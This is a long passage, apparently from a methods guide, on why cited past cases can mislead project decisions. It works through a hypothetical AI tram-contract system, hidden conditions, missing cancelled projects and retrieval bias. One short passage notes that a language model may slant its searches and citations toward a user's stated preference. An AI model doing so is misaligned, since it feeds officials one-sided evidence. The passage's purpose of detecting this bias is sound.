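Hidden conditions distort a comparison more when they are spread unevenly across the options, and they often are, because planners choose an option partly to suit the conditions. A firm that offers a fixed price for a design-and-build contract may take on the risk of whatever lies under the street, so it may bid only where the pipes have already been cleared. Cities with clear streets then sign design-and-build contracts, while cities with unmapped mains use separate contracts for design and construction.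 Any difference in results between the two types of contract may then be partly due to the streets.

A larger case base doesn't remove this problem. *Innovation Patterns in the World Bank Group Portfolio* (Agapitova, Nedayvoda and colleagues, 2026) used text analysis and generative AI to study more than 7,500 project evaluations and found that innovative projects performed better on average. It also lists visionary and supportive leadership among the factors that enable innovation. Good leaders might improve a project whether or not it is innovative, so adding an innovation to a badly led project might achieve little.

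The way the study identified innovation could inflate the association between innovation and project success. According to the *Reproducibility package for Innovation Patterns In The World Bank Group Portfolio*, the researchers tagged projects using keyword lists drafted with language models and reviewed with experts. The data include lessons that evaluators wrote after each project, and an evaluator who knows that a project went well may be more likely to call it innovative.

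### The tram lines, split by what lay under the street

Suppose an engineer finds out, for each of the 60 past tram lines, whether the utility companies had moved their pipes and cables before the city signed the construction contract. A route is *cleared* if they had. The case base has no column for this. As before, a line succeeds if its final cost is no more than 10% above budget.

| Lines that succeeded | Design-and-build | Separate contracts |
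|---|---|---|
| Cleared route | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Uncleared route | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| All lines | 20 of 30 (67%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |

Over all lines, the success rate of design-and-build is 23 percentage points higher than that of separate contracts. But it is 10 points lower on cleared routes and 12 points lower on uncleared routes. Statisticians call such a reversal *Simpson's paradox*. It happens here because 20 of the 25 cleared routes, which are easier, went to design-and-build. Cleared routes made up two thirds of the design-and-build lines but only one sixth of the lines with separate contracts, and this difference outweighs design-and-build's lower success rate within each group.

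The system's explanation that four of the five most similar design-and-build lines finished near budget is still true. But 18 of the 20 successful design-and-build lines had cleared routes, so most or all of those four probably did too. If the new city plans to sign the contract before clearing the pipes from its route, the relevant record for design-and-build is 2 successes in 10.

The city shouldn't rush to sign separate contracts, because only five lines combined them with a cleared route. All five succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as low as 48% (95% confidence interval). If one of the five had run over, their success rate would have been 80%, below the 90% for design-and-build. Two of the 25 lines on cleared routes failed, both of them design-and-build. If the type of contract made no difference, both failures would still fall among the 20 design-and-build lines 63%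 of the time. On uncleared routes, there is about a 39% probability that chance alone would put design-and-build at least as far behind as it was.

The split therefore undermines the case for design-and-build but gives little support to separate contracts. The contrast between routes is far stronger, with 23 of 25 lines succeeding on cleared routes (92%) and 10 of 35 on uncleared routes (29%). The city's records therefore provide more evidence about when to move the pipes than about which contract to sign, which is what the city asked its system.

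An analyst who splits the records by enough conditions will eventually find one that reverses the result by chance. The engineer should therefore choose each condition before looking at the outcomes, as with the similarity weights, and only if there is a reason to think it affects cost.

### Reweighting past results for the new city

Once the engineer has identified a condition, the city can recalculate the success rates for its own circumstances. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study when a result from one population holds in another, a property they call *transportability*. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall Los Angeles result may not apply to them. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the researchers can reweight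 the results by New York's ages:

> P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over all values of z

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is age. The asterisk marks New York, and "do(x)" means that somebody assigned the treatment rather than letting people choose it. The formula takes the result for each age in Los Angeles, multiplies it by the share of New Yorkers of that age, and adds up the products.

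For the tram line, x is the contract, y is success and z is whether the route is cleared. The new city may not know whether the utility companies will finish in time. If its engineers put the chance at 50%, the expected success rate for design-and-build is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20%, or 55%. For separate contracts it is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 32%, or 66%.

| Chance that the route is cleared before signing | Design-and-build | Separate contracts |
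|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 32% |
| 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 50% | 55% | 66% |
| 80% | 76% | 86% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

Separate contracts do better in both groups, so they lead in every row, but never by more than 12 points. Raising the chance of a cleared route from 20% to 80% adds 42 points to the figure for design-and-build. The city would therefore gain more from a month of negotiating with the gas company than from a month of debating the contract.

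These figures depend on several assumptions, including that each combination of contract and route has the same success rate in the new city as in the past ones. That could fail if, for example, the new city's mains are older and nobody has a reliable map of them, so that even a "cleared" street still contains pipes.

The formula also assumes that nothing else affected both the choice of contract and the outcome. The Los Angeles figures come from a trial in which researchers assigned the treatment at random, whereas cities chose their own contracts. If the better-run cities preferred separate contracts, good management could explain why those lines did slightly better within each group, and the formula would wrongly count that difference as an effect of the contract.

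The condition also has to affect the outcome itself, not just accompany something that does. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by replacing age with language skill, which in their example reflects age but has no effect of its own. A New Yorker with a given level of skill may be much older or younger than a Los Angeles resident with the same level, so the result for that level doesn't carry over. The overall Los Angeles result applies without reweighting if the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers differ only in learning the language earlier, but not if the ages differ. Unless someone has measured age, the data look the same in both cases.

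Tram records could have a similar problem in a column headed "utility agreement signed". Past cities might have signed such agreements only after the pipes were out of the way, which would make the column an excellent predictor of success. If the new city's agreement is only a promise to start digging, the same entry is much weaker evidence that its project will succeed.

#### Whether the contract led to the clearing

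The last assumption is that the choice of contract didn't affect whether the route was clear. In Pearl and Bareinboim's third example, a treatment changes a marker in the patient's body, and the marker affects the disease. Part of the treatment's effect passes through the marker, so the weights must reflect how common each level of the marker is under the treatment.

Suppose past cities decided on design-and-build first, and then had the pipes moved because bidders insisted on it. A cleared route would then be one of the things that choosing design-and-build brings about. If the new city would behave in the same way, the weights are two thirds for design-and-build and one sixth for separate contracts, and the calculation gives back the original totals:

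> design-and-build: 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 20% = 67%
>
> separate contracts: 1/6 × 100% + 5/6 × 32% = 43%

If that is what happened, the totals are the right comparison, and the reversal within the groups is no argument against design-and-build. The same 60 records can therefore favour either contract, depending on whether clear streets influenced the choice of contract or resulted from it. No calculation from the table can settle this, but the dates in council minutes or a call to somebody who worked on the project might. Either way, the city could also clear its route first and then sign whichever contract it prefers, an option that the totals don't show.

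### How strong an unknown condition would have to be

In the example the engineer found the hidden condition. More often an analyst suspects that there is one but can't say what it is. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, propose a number for this situation, which they call the *E-value*. It is the smallest strength of association that an unmeasured condition would need to have with both the option and the outcome in order to explain away the whole difference between the options. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is:

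> E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The success rates of 67% and 43% have a ratio of about 1.54, which gives 1.54 + √(1.54 × 0.54), or about 2.45. A hidden condition could therefore explain the entire advantage of design-and-build if it was 2.45 times as common among design-and-build lines and also multiplied the chance of success by 2.45. If one figure is lower, the other has to be higher. For example, a condition only twice as common among design-and-build lines would have to multiply the chance of success by at least 3.3.

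The cleared routes are easily strong enough. They were four times as common among design-and-build lines (20 of 30, against 5 of 30), and they multiplied the success rate by 4.5 for design-and-build and by about 3.1 for separate contracts. VanderWeele and Ding also give a formula for the most that a condition of known strength could distort a ratio:

> B = (a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1)

In this formula, a is the largest factor by which the condition changes the chance of the outcome, and b measures how unevenly the condition is spread between the options. With a at 4.5 and b at 4, B is 2.4. Dividing the observed ratio of 1.54 by 2.4 gives 0.64, so a condition this strong could turn a clear advantage into a clear disadvantage. Its actual effect is smaller. If both contracts had the same share of cleared routes as the whole case base, 25 out of 60, the success rates would be 49% and 60%, a ratio of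 about 0.81.

Whether 2.45 is reassuring depends on what other differences could be hidden. VanderWeele and Ding describe a study where infants fed only on formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as those exclusively breastfed, which gives an E-value of 7.26. The study hadn't adjusted for smoking, but even if smoking quadrupled the risk of death and was twice as common among mothers who did not breastfeed, the ratio would fall only to about 2.4. VanderWeele and Ding considered the evidence that breastfeeding affects childhood leukaemia much weaker, with a ratio of 0.80 and an E-value of 1.8.

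An engineer can use the tram figure in the same way, by checking whether any possible condition could be that strong. An experienced project director might be twice as common on design-and-build lines, but would then have to more than triple the chance of success to explain the difference. A settled specification or a cleared route might well have an effect that large.

The E-value doesn't show whether such a condition exists. It also depends on what the analyst has already adjusted for, and it doesn't cover other problems such as wrong cost figures or missing projects. VanderWeele and Ding recommend calculating it for the edge of the confidence interval as well. The 95% interval for the tram ratio runs from about 0.95 to 2.49. Because this includes 1, which would mean no difference between the contracts, the second E-value is 1, the lowest possible. Chance alone could therefore explain the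 gap, even without a hidden condition.

### A nutrition project that moved from India to Bangladesh

In the 1990s Bangladesh began a large nutrition project modelled on a project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that many people in the aid world regarded as a success. The Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project taught mothers about feeding and gave extra food to malnourished children and pregnant women. Nutrition in Bangladesh improved that decade, but the World Bank's 2005 evaluation, *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, concluded that the project played "a small role, if any", and credited the progress mainly to agriculture.

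The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie analyse this failure in their 2012 book *Evidence-Based Policy*. They use *support factors* to mean the other things that must be in place for a programme to work. The Tamil Nadu project relied on mothers being able to act on what they had learned. In many rural Bangladeshi households, men bought the food, and a live-in mother-in-law could decide who ate what. Some families also shared out the extra food or gave the child less at other meals because of it.

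Cartwright and Hardie argue that the lesson of Tamil Nadu was to teach whoever controls the child's food. In Tamil Nadu that meant teaching the mother, but in many Bangladeshi homes someone else controlled the food. A case base that recorded malnutrition, income and programme design could have rated the two places a close match, because its designers would probably not have thought to record who does the shopping.

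The results in Bangladesh partly fit this explanation. White and Masset (2007), in *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition*, found that the counselling changed what women knew but had less impact beyond that, as one would expect if the women couldn't act on what they learned. But they also found that the project chose participants by poor methods and failed to reach many of the people it was meant for. A project with that problem will have disappointing results no matter who controls the food, so family structure can't be the whole explanation.

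Other health programmes did well in Bangladesh. *Maintaining Momentum Towards the MDGs* (White, Blöndal and colleagues, 2005), a summary of the World Bank's evaluation, reports that better immunisation coverage averted more than 2 million child deaths, at a cost of about $200 per life. Immunisation depends on having a clinic and a parent willing to bring the child, but not on who shares out the family's food. So Bangladesh could be a good match for one programme and a bad match for another, even if the same families took part in both.

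### The same contract under two managers in Kenya

The Bangladesh project differed from its model in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of any one difference. A trial in Kenya came much closer to doing so. The country was short of teachers, and earlier trials in Kenya and India had found that pupils learned more when schools hired additional teachers on short contracts, for much less than civil-service pay. The government wanted to do this nationwide. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) tested whether the results would hold up under government management.

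Researchers sorted 192 schools into groups of three with similar test scores, class sizes and staffing, then drew lots within each group. One school got no additional teacher. Another got one through World Vision Kenya, part of an international charity, and the third got one through the government. The teachers had identical contracts. A similarity measure built on the school records would have treated the three schools in each group as nearly identical.

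After 17 months, scores in the charity's schools were 0.18 standard deviations higher than in schools without an additional teacher. In the government's schools the gain was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Differences in the teachers' recorded characteristics explained little of the gap. A ministry that cited the charity's schools as comparables for its own programme would have expected a gain that its own schools didn't get.

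Looking for the reasons, Bold and colleagues found that schools in the government's part of the trial received fewer monitoring visits and their teachers waited longer for their pay. Four months after the trial's teachers started work, the ministry also hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent civil-service jobs for all teachers hired by the government. The contracts were supposed to make teachers work harder because renewal depended on performance. Bold and colleagues argue that the dispute made the threat of losing the contract less credible, and they could detect the dispute's effect only in the government's schools. A pilot's success can therefore depend on its being too small to provoke a national union.

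The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the gap, because each teacher's manager was chosen by lot, but how late the pay arrived and what the teachers expected from the union were not. The size of the gap, though, depends on an adjustment for the somewhat higher scores that the government's schools happened to start with. With the adjustment, the gains are 0.18 and 0.02. Without it, they are 0.15 and 0.12, and the difference almost disappears. Bold and colleagues give good reasons for adjusting, since they found no sign that anyone had interfered with the draw.

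The government's programme did raise scores, by 0.53 standard deviations, where it combined higher pay, central hiring and training for the school committees that oversaw the teachers. But only four schools had that combination, so this evidence is as weak as the evidence from the five tram lines. The national programme also dropped the training, so even the government's best result was a doubtful comparable for it.

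### How far results vary between settings

Two cases can't show how common such differences are. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, examined a large collection of evaluations of development programmes and found that the effects of similar programmes varied widely. Government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after accounting for study size, so the pattern seen in Kenya also appears elsewhere.

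A forum post with the same title as the article quotes an early draft of it, in which a positive and statistically significant result had a 61% chance of being followed by an insignificant one for the same type of programme and outcome. A small study can miss a real effect, so some of those insignificant results reflect too little data, and the 61% is not the share of programmes that stopped working when they moved.

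Vivalt found that accounting for the characteristics of the studies appreciably reduced the variation. Some of the seemingly unpredictable difference between places therefore comes from things an analyst can record, including who ran the programme. A planning system that stores only what a project did and how it turned out would benefit from recording this too. An average over many trials, like the one ImpactAI calculates, could mislead a ministry if most of those trials tested programmes run by charities.

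### Asking what each success required

Pearl and Bareinboim note that researchers like to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Anyone can write that past tram lines may differ from the new one, and the warning commits them to nothing. It is more useful to state what must be true of the new line for the comparison to hold, because somebody can then check it. The city can do this for each comparable in four steps:

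1. Write down why the comparable succeeded, in a sentence that names a cause.
2. List everything that cause needed in order to work.
3. Check each item for the subject project, and note the evidence.
4. Ask someone who worked on the comparable what is missing from the list.

Take the comparable that finished 4% over budget. The engineer's sentence might be: "One firm did both the design and the building, so it resolved clashes between them without charging the city." The list and the check could then look like this:

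| What the success required | The new line |
|---|---|
| The utility companies had moved their pipes before signing | The gas company has given no date |
| The city had settled the station designs | The council votes on them next spring, after signing |
| The firm had its own tram designers | Two of the three likely bidders do |

The same questions apply to the line that went 45% over, where the aim is to find out whether the new line shares the cause of that failure.

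The fourth step is needed because the engineer can list only conditions that somebody has already thought of. A former site manager is more likely to reveal a hidden condition when asked what nearly went wrong, what was already in place on the first day, and what another city would have to arrange before trying the same thing. "Why did it go well?" is a poor opening question because people tend to credit their own skill. The engineer should ask the contractor as well as the city, and check the answers against dated documents where possible, because people's memories of a successful project become more positive over time.

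Nobody has compared the decisions of cities that used this procedure with those of cities that didn't, so the case for it rests on argument. Pearl and Bareinboim's method depends on the analyst knowing, at least roughly, where two populations may differ, and they accept that this knowledge may be incomplete. The procedure is a way to collect it from the people most likely to have it. With five comparables it takes a few days, which is a small effort for a decision about a €900m tram line.

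When an item on the list fails, the city can adjust the comparable or drop it, as with the harbour tunnel. For some conditions, it can also change the plan. The new city could refuse to sign until the gas company has finished moving the pipes. It could then write in its explanation, "These lines finished near budget after the pipes had been moved. We will sign once ours have been moved too."

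## Checking whether the cited cases are representative

Comparables are *representative* if their outcomes match those of all relevant past projects, including failed and cancelled ones. The five tram lines cited in the explanation were selected in two steps before anyone in the city saw them. Somebody filed a record of each line in the case base after it opened, and the software later retrieved five of the records. Either step can make the comparables unrepresentative, even if every figure in the explanation is correct.

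The city can check retrieval in an afternoon by repeating the search with different settings, but that won't find a line that nobody filed, so filing needs a separate check.

### Lines that nobody filed

The case base holds 60 completed tram lines. Suppose ten more cities signed design-and-build contracts, saw costs rise and cancelled their lines halfway through. These lines have no final cost and no completion report, so nobody added them to the case base.

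Of the 30 design-and-build lines on file, 20 (67%) finished within 10% of budget. With the ten cancelled lines included, the rate falls to 20 of 40 (50%). Of the 30 lines with separate contracts, 13 (43%) met that target, so counting the cancelled lines cuts design-and-build's lead from 23 percentage points to 7.

This assumes that no city cancelled a line with separate contracts. If ten did, the success rate for separate contracts falls to 13 of 40 (33%) and design-and-build leads by 17 points. A city that can't count the cancellations can still work out how many would change the ranking. If all the cancelled lines were design-and-build, it would take 17 of them for design-and-build to fall behind separate contracts (20 of 47 is 42.6%, against 43.3%).

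The missing lines also affect the short list. If the ten cancelled lines had been on file, and were no more or less similar to the new line than the other 30, there would have been a 78% chance that at least one of them was among the five comparables.

Lines that a city cancelled after signing a contract belong in the count, but lines it dropped before choosing one don't, because they are no evidence about contracts. Cancelled lines have no final cost, so they can't go into an average overrun. The 25% average overrun for the 60 lines therefore applies only to lines that get finished. Kahneman's curriculum expert gave both parts of the answer, saying how many similar teams never finished and how long the others took.

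Late projects are also missing from the file until they open. If two lines started in 2018, and one opened on schedule in 2024 while the other is still under construction, only the first is on file. The analyst can avoid this by choosing lines by the year they started, going back far enough that even the slow ones have opened.

### What the World Bank keeps from its cancelled projects

The World Bank (2025) evaluation *Learning in World Bank Lending* found that the bank learns little from cancelled and dropped operations, or from failure generally. The evaluation drew on in-depth studies of 34 lending projects, interviews and project documents. It found no established system for recording what happened when the bank cancelled an approved project or dropped one before approval, sometimes after years of preparation. Apart from occasional evaluations, staff leave only cursory notes in the project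 files.

The World Bank evaluators describe an emergency social project in Iraq where managers urged the team to include a component that the team thought unsuited to the country. The team had to drop it during implementation. In Nepal, the bank dropped or cancelled several projects and components because of political obstacles, and the country team had no way to learn from the pattern.

A water and sewerage project in Panama shows what such a record could contain. Peer reviewers advised the team to promote a tariff scheme and not to rely on expected government subsidies. The team ignored the advice and the subsidies never came, which contributed to the project's cancellation. A case base of completed projects would leave this case out, though anyone planning a water project that depends on a promised subsidy would want to see it.

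Staff memory is a poor substitute because, according to the evaluation, informal knowledge sharing tends to favour perceived successes and ignore failures. The evaluators attribute this partly to a culture of meeting targets and projecting success, which the bank shares with other development banks. Their evidence is qualitative, and they don't estimate how many cancelled projects are missing or how much the lessons would have improved later projects. The World Bank's *Evaluating the Knowledge Bank*, which summarises the findings, suggests stronger requirements for learning from dropped and cancelled projects. BRAC, a development organisation, already publishes an annual Failure Report on programmes that didn't work.

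### How survivors make risk look good

Missing failures raise the average, and the organisational researcher Jerker Denrell argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that they can also make a risky practice look better than a safe one when the two perform equally well overall. Denrell was writing about managers, who learn from the companies that still exist and from the successes described in business books, but don't see the companies that took the same risks and went bankrupt.

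The same thing can happen with tram lines. Suppose that lines built by a cautious method always finish 30% over budget. With a risky method, half finish exactly on budget and half head for a 60% overrun. Both methods average a 30% overrun. But if cities cancel every line heading for an overrun of more than 50%, all the completed lines built by the risky method will have finished on budget. A system that searched only completed lines would recommend the risky method every time, and it could cite real cases in support.

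Keeping records of failed projects doesn't fully solve the problem, because people describe the same behaviour differently once they know the result. Denrell told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that we tend to call a decision "visionary" if it turned out well and "reckless" if it didn't, although random events affect every firm's performance. A text search could therefore miss a failed project that involved the same choice as the successful ones, because its report describes that choice in different words. Searching descriptions written before the outcome was known, such as the original business case, reduces this risk.

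### Records that nobody may show

Some outcomes are recorded but confidential. A contractor may not want competitors to see its costs, and a ministry may not want voters to see them. At the World Bank, evaluators say some knowledge about countries is confidential, which makes it hard to organise and share.

An analyst who knows how many records are missing can still calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates. Suppose the ten missing design-and-build lines did open, but their contracts keep the final costs secret. If all ten failed, the success rate is 20 of 40 (50%), and if all ten succeeded, it is 30 of 40 (75%). Even the lowest rate is above the 43% for separate contracts, so the missing costs don't affect the ranking in this example. If the range included 43%, the ranking would be uncertain.

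For this calculation, the owner of the case base only has to disclose how many records are withheld and the contract type of each. Leaving those records out gives 67%, which implicitly assumes that the withheld projects did as well as the public ones.

### The dispute over infrastructure overruns

Researchers have long argued about the sampling behind the best-known data on cost overruns. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and two co-authors published a study of 258 transport projects in 20 countries. They found that 86% had gone over budget and that the average overrun was 28% after adjusting for inflation. Writers often round the 86% to "nine out of ten projects".

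Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the study in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), calling its conclusions "akin to being fake news". They argued that the sample was not statistically representative and should have contained 383 projects, and they accused Flyvbjerg's team of cherry-picking. They also argued that overruns should be measured from the budget at contract signing, which usually gives a smaller overrun, rather than from the budget at the decision to build.

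Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the 2002 study had itself described the sample as probably unrepresentative. They had included every project with valid and reliable data, and they saw no evidence for the charge of cherry-picking. They also argued that the sample understates overruns, because organisations that keep good cost data probably also manage projects well in other ways, and monitoring costs may itself improve performance. Managers with bad results also have a reason to withhold their figures, and those who release figures can pick the most flattering estimate.

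The argument about 383 projects doesn't matter, because the 258 projects were chosen by availability rather than at random, and a larger set chosen the same way has the same flaw. The figure of 383 is close to what a textbook formula gives for a random sample with a margin of error of five percentage points. If the 258 projects had been a random sample, the margin around 86% would have been about 4 points, and 125 more projects would have cut it to about 3.5. Because the sample wasn't random, Flyvbjerg and colleagues' defence that their results are statistically significant doesn't answer the objection either. The growth of their data to 806 and later 2,062 projects doesn't answer it, since they say that the set of 806 is probably unrepresentative too.

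Their argument that the bias makes overruns look smaller is plausible, but they infer this rather than measure it. The bias could also run the other way, because notorious projects attract researchers. For example, Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that, of the American highway studies Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited as more reliable, one in Utah deliberately included all projects with unusually large overruns, and one in Florida looked only at projects that had run over on cost and time.

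The two sides also disagree about Australia. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui quote the Grattan Institute, a think tank, which concluded that most Australian transport projects cost close to what was announced. The figures below come from the reply by Flyvbjerg and colleagues.

| Data | Projects | Share over budget | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg's 2002 study | 258 | 86% | 28% |
| Grattan, collected by hand | 51 | 65% | 52% |
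| Grattan, from a consultancy's database | 542 | 34% | 24% |
| A 2012 study by Love and co-authors | 58 | 95% | not given |

Much of the gap comes from how the researchers treated missing and extreme values. Grattan lacked early cost data for 68% of its projects and assumed that none of them had an early overrun. If it found no public evidence of an overrun, it counted the project as on budget. It also removed 56 projects from the database because their overruns exceeded the largest in the hand-collected set. Grattan acknowledged that its figures may well understate overruns. Flyvbjerg's team leaves out projects with missing data, which is safer than counting them as successes but still assumes that the omitted projects resemble the rest.

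In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) answered that the evidence for Flyvbjerg's explanation of overruns rests on "methodological artifacts". In *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019) responded that their critics had quietly corrected one of 14 alleged statistical errors and ignored the other 13. This exchange did not settle the sampling question. To settle it, outsiders would need to see which projects Flyvbjerg's team considered and why it rejected some of them, but the team says its sources often insist on non-disclosure agreements.

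#### Following every project from the start

Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, avoids much of this problem by starting from a list made before the outcomes were known. He tracked the cost estimates of 292 investments in Sweden's national transport plans between 2010 and 2022, including some unfinished projects. Estimates rose by an average of 28% for projects that moved from early to late planning, but costs rose by an average of only about 7% after construction was approved. The most common change during planning was close to zero, but a minority of projects with very large increases raised the average.

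As Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui said, the overrun is smaller when it is measured from a later budget. But Flyvbjerg's team would reply that a council that commits itself during planning does so on the earlier figure, and Eliasson argues that Swedish projects are in practice locked in early. Suppose a council approves a tram line at €800m, signs the contract at €900m and pays €960m. The line is 20% over the first budget and 7% over the second, so whether it counts as a success under the tram system's 10% limit depends on which budget is on file.

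An overrun rate from Swedish projects can't be applied worldwide. Swedish planners rarely remove a project from the plan, so there are few cancellations to lose track of. Eliasson, who also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, adjusted for rising prices with a construction index that grew faster than general inflation, which makes the cost increases look smaller. His method of starting from the plan is still the one to copy. For tram lines, an analyst could start from a national list of signed contracts and find out what happened to each one.

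#### Why built projects are a selected group

Even a complete list of built projects leaves out the proposals that nobody chose. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that selecting which proposals to build can produce overruns by itself. Suppose ten proposed tram lines would each cost €900m. The estimators put five at €800m and five at €1,000m, so they are right on average. The council builds the five with the lower estimates, and each finishes 12.5% over budget.

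Eliasson and Fosgerau prove the general result for a project's payoff, which can be any measure that influences the decision:

> E(Y − X | selected) > 0

Predicted payoffs match actual payoffs on average across all proposals, but they are too high on average among the selected ones, and the bias grows as selection gets stricter. Average overruns therefore don't prove that planners lied, although Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deliberate deception also occurs.

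The city should ask whether its own line was chosen in a similar way to the lines already built. If the council picked it from ten proposals because it looked cheap, the record of built lines is a fair guide. If it is still one of the ten, that record may be too pessimistic, because nobody has yet selected it for its low estimate.

### Cases that the search leaves out

The tram system searched only design-and-build lines, so its explanation omits the three successes among the five most similar lines with separate contracts. The two lists together contain seven successes among ten lines. Seven can't be split equally between two groups of five, so one type of contract had to have more successes than the other.

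**Near-duplicates** make the list seem to cover more projects than it does. A city may build a tram line in three stages and file three records, or an auditor and a lender may each write a report on the same project. These records have almost the same description, so a search that finds one tends to find them all. If three of the four successes were stages of a single line, the explanation would rest on three projects, two of which succeeded. The exact 95% interval for two out of three runs from 9% to 99%. The system should count each project once and fill the freed places with the next most similar projects. Lines built by the same contractor in the same years are separate projects, but they also tend to succeed or fail together.

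**Projects that turn up in many searches** are harder to notice, because each explanation looks reasonable by itself. Some records have text embeddings that lie close to those of many others. Computer scientists call these records *hubs*. A long report that touches on every aspect of building a tram line could become one. If the line finished on budget by luck, that result would be cited in support of dozens of recommendations.

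The test is to search for the five closest matches to each of the 60 lines among the other 59, then count how often each line appears as a match. The searches return 300 matches, an average of five per line. A line that appears 30 times is worth checking, because it may be a typical project or may just have a wordy report.

**The user's stated preference** can also bias which cases are retrieved. If an official types "Show that design-and-build suits our tram line", a language model that writes its own search terms might search for "successful design-and-build tram projects". An embedding search would then favour reports that describe a success. The model can add further bias when it chooses which retrieved records to cite.

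Naming a favourite project or using words associated with success in a request could change which cases the system retrieves. Two experiments from 2026 make this a reasonable worry, although neither tested stated preferences. The small model that van Dort and Heuss examined tended to cite documents that shared a name with the question, and the embedding search in *Retrieved but not ranked* seemed to match literal nouns.

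The city can measure how the wording of a request affects which cases its system cites. It enters the same project three times, once asking for evidence in favour of design-and-build, once asking for evidence against it and once stating no preference, and then compares the lists of cases. If the lists differ, the simplest remedy is to base the search on the project's own data (18 km, 80% in streets) and leave out the official's message.

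### How little four out of five can show

Even if both filters worked perfectly and the five lines were a random sample of similar lines, the 95% interval for the true success rate would run from 28% to 99%. Four or more successes in five would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 28%, and four or fewer would be equally rare if it were just over 99%.

If the true rate is 50%, as it is when the ten cancelled lines are included, each set of five outcomes is like five tosses of a fair coin. Five of the 32 possible sequences have exactly four successes and one has five, so the chance of four or more successes is 6 in 32, or 19%.

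That holds for someone who searches once. An analyst who is free to try several similarity settings has more chances to find a good result. With five settings that return completely different lines, the chance that at least one gives four or more successes is:

> 1 − (26/32)⁵ ≈ 65%

In practice the lists overlap, which lowers the figure. Suppose each new setting replaces only the line that has been on the list longest, so that the five lists cover nine different lines. The chance is then about 40%. If all five settings return the same lines, it is 19% again.

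The cited cases can be unrepresentative even if the analyst is honest. A supplier may have tried several settings during development and kept the one whose examples looked most convincing, and the city would know that setting only as the default.

Besides similarity, somebody can also adjust the limit for success and the number of lines shown. In order of similarity, the overruns of the five lines were 4%, 9%, −2%, 8% and 45%. Four of the five succeeded with a limit of 10%, but only two would with a limit of 5%. If the screen had room for only the first four lines, the explanation could say that all of them succeeded under the 10% limit.

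### What to ask for

The city can ask for five things before it accepts the explanation. Most take a few minutes once someone has found the cancelled lines.

| What to ask for | Answer in the tram example |
|---|---|
| The denominator | 40 design-and-build contracts signed, 30 lines finished, five cited |
| The base rate | 20 of 40 succeeded, or 20 of the 30 finished lines |
| The retrieval rule, fixed beforehand | The similarity weights, the number of lines and the 10% limit, with the date on which somebody set them |
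| The results for the other option | Three of the five most similar lines succeeded, and 13 of all 30 |
| The nearest contrary case | The fifth most similar line, which finished 45% over budget |

The denominator of the success rate should count every line with a signed contract, so that it includes lines that were later cancelled. If nobody knows how many lines cities cancelled, the explanation should include the words "of the lines in our records", and the city should treat the rate as an upper estimate unless it has reason to think the missing lines did well.

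The base rate often makes the comparable cases look less impressive. A system that picked five of the 30 finished design-and-build lines at random would get at least four successes 45% of the time, so four successes out of five is no sign that lines like the new one do better than design-and-build lines in general.

The retrieval rule needs a date to show that somebody set it before seeing the outcomes. If the city receives the system with the rule already set, it can run several other defensible settings and ask for the number of successes under each. The city learns much more from counts of four, four, three, four and two than from the first count alone.

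**The results for the other option** have to come from cases selected by the same rule. Otherwise, a supplier could use one set of weights to find the five closest design-and-build lines and a different set to find the five closest lines built under separate contracts. Even then, hidden conditions can distort the comparison, as with the moved pipes that reversed the ranking of the two contracts.

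**The nearest contrary case** is the most similar line that used the recommended contract and failed. The system should always show it and its similarity rank, even when all five comparables succeeded. Ten of the 30 finished design-and-build lines failed, so if similarity had nothing to do with success, the nearest failure would rank about third on average. In the tram example it ranks fifth, and chance alone would put it fifth or lower 18% of the time. If the nearest failure ranked twentieth, that would be much stronger evidence that lines like the new one succeed. If a cancelled line is more similar than any of the five, the city should read about that one first.

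## Presenting the cases to the person who decides

Once the city has the counts for both contracts and the nearest contrary case, it has to show them to the official who will choose. Cases can help the official notice when the system is wrong, but they can also make the official more willing to agree with it whether or not it is right. Researchers call accepting an AI system's wrong advice *over-reliance*.

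A rise in agreement doesn't show which of these has happened. Suppose officials review 100 recommendations, and for each one they either accept the system's contract or choose the other. Their accuracy is:

> accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here p is the share of recommendations that are right, a is the share of right advice that the officials accept, and b is the share of wrong advice that they accept. Suppose the system is right on 70 of 100 recommendations. Without cases, the officials accept 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, so they choose correctly 74% of the time. With cases on the screen, they accept 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. The number of recommendations they accept rises from 68 to 84 but their accuracy falls to 72%, so a supplier that measured only acceptance would report a success.

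*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (whether people find it coherent) from its utility (whether it helps them reach their goal). Three of the five experiments from 2018 to 2023 described below measured only people's opinions of the explanations.

### Whether people find the cases fair

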